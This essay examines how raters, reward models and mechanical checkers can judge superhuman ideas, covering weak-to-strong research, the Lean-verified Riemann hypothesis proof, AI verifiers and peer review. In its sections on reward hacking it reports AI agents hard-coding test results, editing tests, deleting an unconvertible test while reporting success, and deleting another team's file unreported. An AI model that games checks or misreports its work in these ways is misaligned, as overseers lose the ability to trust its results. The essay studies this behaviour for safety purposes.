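In 2026 this problem briefly looked solved. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the same measure with a preference dataset and two small models. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

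The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how they scored against the true labels. Someone training a judge of superhuman ideas would have no such score. The researchers also tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they tried a leading method on Anthropic's own training system with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

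Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found the same fragility in reward models. They trained students on a weak teacher's preferences from one dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by about 1.5 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.5 on another. A different student beat its teacher on the original dataset but did slightly worse than it on another. To address this, they limited how far training could move the student's internal representations from their starting point. This gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one case the student was still 2.6 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

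### Predicting ratings and judging truth

The main doubt about all these methods is that a reward model learns to predict what raters would choose, which differs from what is good wherever the raters are wrong. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and get 90 right, and their ten mistakes follow a pattern, such as a liking for long answers. A reward model that always picked the better answer would agree with the raters on 90 pairs, while one that had also learned their mistakes would agree on all 100. Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts ratings held out from training, so both the training and the test would favour the model that copies the raters' mistakes.

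Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked recovered about five percentage points more of the gap on the ChatGPT task, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

More encouragingly, Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did, apparently because another model's mistakes are hard to predict. Human mistakes may be much easier to predict, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so may represent what a person would say very well. They list this as an important difference between their experiment and the real problem.

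Training a judge only on easy examples doesn't determine whether it will go beyond its raters on hard ones. Raters are right about easy examples, so "pick the true answer" and "pick the answer a careful person would believe" fit the data equally well. The two rules give different answers only on hard cases, where nobody has labels. Which one the model follows there depends on which is easier for it to learn.

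*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how often models pick up on something other than truth when trained on easy examples or without labels. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When one of the solutions had extra punctuation instead, most lost less than five. In another test, the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

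In one test, a detector trained only on simple comparisons of numbers was fairly good at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when it used a 70-billion-parameter model, but it did poorly with a smaller model.

If a quality means nothing to the model beforehand, methods without labels cannot find it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Without labels, the model did no better than chance at guessing which poems the researchers favoured. People's labels can be only slightly better than chance. The same researchers asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models are far better than people. The labels collected as training examples were right 53.8% of the time.

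To find out which rule a reward model has learned, developers need cases in which the raters are wrong and someone else knows the truth. They could have non-specialists rate answers that specialists have already judged, train a reward model on those ratings, and then test it only on the answers the non-specialists misrated. If the model's judgments match the specialists' on those answers, it has gone beyond the people who trained it. Burns and colleagues made this comparison using small models as teachers. In a few of the most successful cases, the student model agreed with the truth more often than with its teacher.

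Ideas that experts first dismissed and later accepted would better test whether a learned judge can go beyond the people who trained it. AlphaGo's move 37 is one example, since leading players doubted it at first. But a language model has probably read how move 37 turned out and would praise it from memory. A fair test needs ideas that succeeded only after the model's training data ends, and raters who judged those ideas before anyone knew they would succeed.

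## Replacing the rater with a mechanical check

A model trained on human ratings to judge answers may have picked up the raters' mistakes, and developers can rarely tell. A mechanical checker, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, avoids this problem because it accepts or rejects outputs by fixed rules. Where people can write such rules, they can train a model without rating its answers.

When only one output in 10,000 was a good idea, a rater who approved 5% of the bad ones found that only 0.2% of the outputs she approved were good. If a mechanical checker judges the same outputs and accepts only one bad output in a billion, about one in 100,000 of the outputs it accepts is bad.

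A checker is also fast enough to run on every output. The rater needed 830 hours to judge 10,000 outputs at five minutes each. A checker that takes ten seconds per output would need 28 hours on one computer, or less than two minutes on 1,000 computers.

A proof checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones, whatever the proof is about. It can do this without understanding the idea, just as people can see who won the game without understanding AlphaGo's move 37. The rater's ability therefore no longer limits which ideas can earn a reward, though the model still has to produce them.

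### Which tasks suit a checker

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify, and proofs, programs and essays meet them to very different degrees.

| Wei's condition | Proof written in Lean | Program with tests | Essay |
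|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, if the task is clear | No |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | Usually | No |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, if quality means truth | Depends on what the tests cover | Loosely, since raters disagree |
| Solutions can be ranked by degree | No | Partly, by share of tests passed | Roughly |

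The essay does badly because, as Wei notes, checking every statement in it can take longer than writing it. He is more optimistic about software. He says a layperson can quickly tell whether a site like Instagram works, even though it took engineers years to build. This is true only of what the layperson can see, such as whether a photograph has loaded. She can't tell whether the site stores her password securely.

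A proof meets every condition except the last. Wei says developers can work around this by averaging yes-or-no results over many problems, which gives them a smooth measure of progress. Averaging doesn't help with a single unsolved problem, where every attempt scores zero until one succeeds. Factoring the product of two enormous primes is an extreme case, because a wrong guess gives no hint about how to make a better one. Progress on a proof is easier to measure because people can break it into smaller theorems and check each one, but someone has to choose smaller theorems that help prove the original one.

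Factoring isn't strictly a counterexample to Wei's law, because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But nobody knows which unsolved problems are possible to solve, so we can't use the law to predict which will be solved next.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest superhuman idea that a checker has selected so far. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and is closely tied to how the primes are spread out. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann suggested that wherever else it equals zero, the real part of the input is exactly 1/2.

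On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an internal version of Claude. He began in earnest on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several existing methods. By the next day they had also proved a generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

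Techno-Science (2026) describes Alpöge steering the work towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Claude's share grew over time. Part of the argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested the chain's length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics and wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So although he knew the project best, he could not fully assess the result.

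Few people had expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same article mentions a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Masullo called the draft incomplete and released it only because of Alpöge's announcement. If the draft holds up, the theorem was within human reach, though not necessarily by Claude's route. Mathematicians are still checking it, whereas computers verified Alpöge's much longer proof in a day.

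That proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, certified that the proof was correct. Mint (2026) quotes their statement and explains how members of the two communities had checked it.

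They ran the checks on a copy of the proof exported as plain data, because Lean files are programs and a malicious one could interfere with the software checking it. Several checkers went through the copy. One was Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that verifies each step, and the others were separate programs in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two of these, nanoda, which took about 28 minutes, and con-leche, which took just over three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

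A valid proof of the wrong theorem would have passed all of these checks. Two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the Lean library, and the two matched. The Mathlib statement is older than the proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it, so nobody could have worded it to fit Claude's argument. Sutherland also tested whether the proof would yield a differently worded but mathematically equivalent statement of the hypothesis.

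Someone can also cheat through a proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proving them. Lean allows a file to add new axioms, so a file that added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which allows picking an element from any collection that isn't empty.

People made judgements at several points. Alpöge judged which approaches looked promising, and generations of mathematicians had already decided that the hypothesis was worth proving. People had also judged that the Mathlib statement expresses Riemann's hypothesis. Anyone who accepts the result has to trust the checkers too, but the reasons for trusting them don't depend on Claude. Nobody, however, assessed the argument step by step, as a rater would have had to do under RLHF.

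The checkers verified that the proof is correct, but they did not show what is new or useful in it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Early reviewers say that a core idea is to apply to the integers some methods from the Weil conjectures, theorems about counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. Datta reports that one team has compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, but that is still far longer than most people would want to read.

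Mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics. Understanding AI says the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it contains any. The proof belongs in grade two as evidence that the hypothesis is true, because people can check it with a program's help. Nobody has yet judged whether it offers ideas for other problems, and the checkers would have accepted a proof that offered none just as readily.

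### Search with an automatic score

Some checks give a score instead of a yes or no, which makes it possible to search for better answers in small steps. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works this way. People write an evaluator, a program that scores any candidate solution. Language models propose changes to existing programs, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones go back to the language models as starting points for more changes.

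One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. An evaluator only has to confirm that no two hexagons overlap and that none sticks out, and measure the outer one. The best previously known arrangement needed an outer hexagon with sides of 3.943, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.931. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in that setting for 56 years.

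The score lets a search reach a solution that the model would almost never write in one go. The search keeps each slightly better arrangement of hexagons and builds the next one from it, so the model needs to make only a series of modest improvements. Wei adds that the search can fit itself entirely to one problem. That would be a fault in ordinary machine learning, where developers want a model that handles new cases, but with an unsolved problem they care only about solving that one.

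People never have to rate a candidate, but they do have to make sure the evaluator is correct. If the evaluator ignored overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a unit, a long enough search would probably return hexagons that overlap by slightly less than that.

### How a check goes wrong

A proof checker's weakest point is the statement it checks the proof against. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze explains that Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to read that statement and decide whether it means the same as the original conjecture.

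Mistakes are easy to make when writing a statement in Lean. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is therefore false in Lean, because 3 − 5 + 5 comes to 5. If a conjecture contained a mistake like this, a model could refute it in a few lines, and the checker would rightly accept the refutation, but the intended conjecture would remain unsettled. Many people have had reason to read the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, so a mistake there would probably have been noticed, but the Lean version of a new conjecture may have had only one reader.

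Programs are harder to check than proofs because tests cover only some of the cases, which is how so many of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed in Iyengar's comparison. People also write bad tests. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

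In training, models can learn to exploit such gaps just as they learn to exploit a rater's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In programming, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can write the expected test results straight into its code, or edit the files that contain the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests agents in an environment that makes both easy. There, hidden extra tests did little to improve detection, while a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases. So catching agents that cheat a mechanical check may again require a judge.

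Reward hacking also happens in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company counts an agent as cheating if it fools a scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

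Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the results depend heavily on the scenarios and on what counts as cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same model has a rate of 11%, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 78% for Grok.

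Even the lowest rate is high for anyone searching for rare ideas. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in one run out of 10,000 and cheats its way past the check in 0.8% of runs. Then only about 1.2% of the passing runs are real solutions. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, since agents get chances to cheat many times a day. Cheating should be much rarer when the check is a proof checker and someone other than the agent has set the statement to be proved, because the agent then has much less to exploit.

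### Checking work that has no exact rule

For many tasks, such as booking a flight on a website, nobody can write an exact test, so developers use a language model as an automatic verifier. The evidence in such a task is a long series of screenshots, and the agent may claim a success it never achieved. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared their Universal Verifier with two older verifiers on two sets of task attempts, 140 labelled by experts at Microsoft and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

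| Verifier | Failures it passed (Microsoft set, outside set) | Successes it rejected (Microsoft set, outside set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The researchers used the Microsoft set while developing their verifier, so 8% is probably the fairer estimate of how often it passes a failed attempt. That is a large improvement on the older verifiers, and it matters for published results too. WebVoyager's own verifier passed 91% of GPT-5's attempts at the benchmark, while the new one passed 71%. The new verifier also rejected nearly a third of real successes, though. A verifier with these error rates is tolerable for training a model to book flights, because the model succeeds often enough to learn anyway, but it would be little use to someone looking for one good idea in 10,000.

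The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison can't show more than that, because it treats the human labels as correct. The verifier did sometimes catch things people had missed. When the outside annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. So it partly serves as a check on the annotators' judgments, but it can't be much more reliable than their idea of success.

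### Writing the standard

One of the researchers spent three weeks on the Universal Verifier, running 32 rounds of experiments and writing about 2,000 lines of instructions for the language model inside it. Roughly half of the improvement came from better marking schemes. When language models wrote the schemes, they often added requirements that the task didn't mention. If a model wrote a scheme and applied it in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done, so the researchers had it write the scheme before it saw the agent's work.

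Rosset and colleagues also gave the job to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Using their general principles but not the expert's instructions, the agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day. It made small, cautious changes and missed the larger redesigns that had helped most. When it started from the expert's finished version, it improved that version further. This suggests that AI can already do much of the refining, though the expert's main contribution was deciding what to check.

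Some of those decisions were about what people want, such as whether an agent has succeeded if it books a table through a different site from the one the user asked for. The researchers assumed that most users would be happy as long as they got the table, but would not forgive an agent for buying a warranty they hadn't asked for. They couldn't list every unwanted side effect in advance, so they had the verifier search for them separately.

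Wei sees this kind of preparation as an opportunity, because once people have written something such as an answer key or thorough tests, they can check any number of answers quickly. Tests written in an afternoon could check a million programs. But a mistake in the tests affects every verdict, and training will favour programs that exploit it.

Superhuman ideas also pose the same problem here as they did with answer keys, because whoever writes the standard will probably leave out ideas nobody has had yet. The checks that worked for the Riemann hypothesis and the hexagons avoid this by specifying only the result. Lean accepts any valid argument, including one no mathematician would have thought of, and the hexagon evaluator checks an arrangement regardless of how anyone found it.

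Specifying the result isn't always enough, because someone also has to measure it. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Proposing it takes a few seconds, and most people would agree that it should be judged by whether it makes people healthier, but finding that out would take years.

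## Judging research ideas that have no quick test

Many research ideas, like that diet, have no quick test. Someone can suggest a new cause of Alzheimer's disease in an afternoon, but it may take ten years of trials to find out whether the suggestion was any good. With some ideas, such as a view about which questions a field should work on next, nobody may ever find out. Scientists still have to choose between ideas, mostly through peer review, in which researchers read and score each other's work. The record of peer review is probably the best guide to how well raters could pick out superhuman research ideas.

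### How often reviewers agree

Leike uses peer review to support his principle. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees reading the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. For papers the conference selects for talks or "spotlight" slots, he puts agreement at 94%.

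*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that produced these numbers. The organisers of the 2021 conference sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

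Committees that reject most papers will often agree by luck. These two accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and two committees accepting that many at random would agree 64.9% of the time. The agreement beyond luck is therefore

(0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649)

which is a little over a third of the way from luck to perfect agreement.

The 94% is much less impressive. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights, the other picked 25, and they had three in common. Committees picking that many at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would pass over nearly everything. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how the results would change if the conference were more or less selective:

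| Share of papers accepted | Improvement on luck | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 35% | 42.7% |
| 22.7% (the actual share) | 35% | 50.6% |
| 16.0% | 25% | 63.2% |
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 8% | 88.8% |

People looking for a 1-in-10,000 idea would be far more selective than the bottom row.

Leike is right that the reviewers did better than chance with about 1% of the authors' effort. But they needed so little effort partly because they were reading the results of the authors' 1,000 hours of work. A finished paper contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, which an untested idea lacks.

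### Whether the scores are right

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Seven years later, they looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

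The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The researchers concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

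Some of this is expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure attention as well as merit. But reviewers also answered a separate question about whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations. If we treat citations as the true measure of quality and apply the bell-curve formula for best-of-n, a rater with a correlation of 0.16 who picks the idea they rate highest out of 100 gains 0.4 standard deviations over the average idea. Gaining a full standard deviation would take around three billion ideas.

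*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a larger study with similar results, covers submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Review scores had essentially no relationship with how disruptive a paper later proved to be, as measured from the citation network. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). A disruptive paper isn't necessarily a good one, and the recent papers have had little time to affect later research.

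### Reviewers and unusual ideas

A shared dislike of unusual ideas would do more harm than noisy scores, because averaging more reviews would not remove it.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for a dislike of novelty in a medical school's grant competition. They had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers liked a little novelty, but they marked down the most novel fifth of proposals. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, estimated that proposals dropped 4.5 percentile places for each standard deviation of novelty. Doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of that drop.

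Specialists also gave lower scores than researchers from further afield, by about one point out of ten across the whole range of expertise. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. Specialists also seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart.

Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals really were. They controlled for the applicants' publication records and several features of the proposals, but could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case reviewers were right to mark them down.

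*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at journals, which accepted novel manuscripts more often. The study examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional did better still, so the journals seem to have favoured familiar work with a new element. Reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, and much of the preference came from editors.

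The two findings are consistent if results are what persuade people. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that journals can welcome novelty because authors submit evidence that can persuade a sceptic. A grant applicant has only the idea to offer, and an RLHF rater would likewise have only the idea to judge.

To find out who judges new ideas best, Justin Berg of Stanford's business school had 339 circus professionals watch videos of new acts and predict how much audiences would like them (Lee, 2016). He then showed the videos to more than 13,000 people. Performers who created acts overrated their own but judged other people's better than managers did. The managers, most of whom had once been creators, undervalued unusual acts. In a follow-up, Berg had some volunteers invent products and others list criteria for judging products. The inventors were more likely to recognise the best of four product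 ideas, which was also very novel.

If this holds for research, the best raters are people who have ideas of their own, and contractors who only rate are in the same position as the managers. But according to the abstract of Berg's paper in Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, the creators' advantage shrank among those whose own poor ideas had succeeded anyway. Berg could also measure success easily, because an audience can decide in minutes whether it likes a circus act. And the creators were judging the work of their peers, whereas no human rater could have produced a superhuman idea.

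### Experts rating AI's research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal about ways of prompting language models, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel (5.6 out of 10 against 4.8). The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.3 against 6.6), but that difference could easily be chance.

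The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Most came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, so generating more soon stopped adding new ones.

The reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, and were almost unrelated to how feasible they thought it was. The reviewers also agreed little with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and tested whether one half could tell which ideas the other had put in the top quarter and which in the bottom. It could 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers scored 66.0% at NeurIPS and 71.9% at ICLR.

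To test these ratings, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

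| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind the human ones, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, and that is unlikely to be chance.

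The reviewers' comments explain some of this. Before the experiments, many assumed the proposed method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards they saw that it hardly beat a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run. The AI also often proposed large studies with human participants. Reviewers found these exciting, but the people carrying out the ideas replaced them with automatic scoring. This happened with six AI ideas, and excluding them did not change the result.

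Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related for most measures, and among the AI's ideas the more exciting ones tended to do worse. A model trained on the earlier scores would have learned to write ideas that sound exciting. Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may well have better ideas. But the reviewers were experts with plenty of publications, and there's no reason to think experts have become better at predicting how experiments will turn out.

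Other researchers later used the ratings from the 2024 study to see how much a judge could learn from them. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) found that two experts rating the same idea's novelty gave identical scores 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Scores drawn at random from the same distribution would be identical roughly 16% of the time and within one point roughly 44% of the time. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split each idea's reviewers into two halves and found that the correlation between the halves' scores was about 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility.

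AI judges can match these ratings about as well as people do, but the agreement is weak in both cases. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the feasibility scores of AI critics had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.38 with the experts' average. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) mentions a purpose-built novelty score that had a correlation of 0.384 with experts, while asking GPT-5 Mini gave 0.385. Si and colleagues had warned that an AI judge might agree with people more consistently than people agree with each other and still rely on superficial cues.

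Some newer studies again collect only ratings. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts each scored five AI proposals for novelty, feasibility and likely impact. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) is more relevant to superhuman ideas, because its method looks for research directions that make sense but that researchers would be unlikely to think of. Raters scored how coherent, feasible, novel, obvious and worth pursuing each idea was. The experts in Si's study could not predict which of much more ordinary ideas would work, so high scores for these ideas would show little more than that people find them appealing.

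### Whether an idea is new

Novelty should be easier to judge than promise, because the evidence already exists in the literature. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of the authors judged 51 ideas with the most closely related papers in front of them. They counted an idea as novel if it differed from each of those papers in its purpose, its method or the way of testing it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64, far higher than among the experts in Si's study. The comparison favors them a little, since they had worked on the rules together and used only three categories. But the result suggests that much of the disagreement about novelty comes from reviewers having different papers in mind, which a search tool can fix.

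The search has to find the right paper, though. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. He had misunderstood the word "open" on the website that lists the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that it meant only that he didn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and mostly deleted their posts.

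A proof checker would not have helped, because it can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. A search can refute the claim that nobody has done something before but can never quite prove it, and the same is true of the claim that a piece of code has no security hole. Here the correction came quickly because an expert on these problems was paying attention and the claim concerned famous questions with a public list. An idea in an obscure area of chemistry that only looks new might go unchallenged for years, and raters would reward a model for rediscovering it.

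The Decoder also quotes Terence Tao's view that AI's most immediate value in mathematics is in this kind of search. So the same ability that caused the embarrassment could help raters check whether an idea is new.

### Learning from what happened later

Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the known results of past research instead of on opinions, then using it to predict how well a new idea would work. Because those results already exist, developers wouldn't need to wait ten years for each piece of feedback.

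Good outcome data takes a lot of work if people have to create it. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If each comparison used two new ideas and each idea took 103 hours to carry out, as in Si's study, 2,000 comparisons would take over 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's work. AI agents that can run experiments might make this practical in computer science, but they wouldn't help much with a drug trial.

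Citations are free, and some researchers already use them to judge ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a benchmark that estimates an idea's feasibility partly from the citations of papers related to each of the idea's steps. But citations are an especially poor guide to unusual work. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) reports that papers introducing a new topic to their field gained no significant citation advantage over five years unless other researchers took up the topic. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the related point that short-term citation counts can miss the value of novel research.

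A judge trained on five-year citations would therefore learn to prefer ideas that a field is ready for. Waiting 20 years would correct some of the errors, but by then the field would have moved on from the training examples. As with move 37, a language model might also remember how famous papers turned out. In the 2024 idea study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed which of two ICLR submissions, both rewritten as proposals, the conference had accepted. It was right 71.4% of the time. On the study's own new ideas, the same method matched the experts' ratings 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The new ideas had no results that could have leaked to the model, but their ratings were also noisier, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from memory.

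### Handing alignment research to AI

The argument about judging ideas matters most to people who want AI to do alignment research, since a mistaken approval there could put an unsafe system into use. Leike's case for doing so depends on people finding that research easier to evaluate than to do. He adds that, even without AI, if evaluating a solution were as hard as finding one, a person who found it couldn't persuade anyone else to use it, and every developer would have to solve the problem alone.

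In the online discussion that followed, one commenter argued that people can reasonably trust a human colleague's proposal more than a model's. The colleague may have made an honest mistake, but nobody picked the proposal out of thousands because it looked sound. A colleague's record of good work on other problems is also some reason to trust them on this one. This seems a good answer to Leike. Human research gets by with weak evaluation partly because most researchers are trying to be right, and training a model against its raters removes that advantage.

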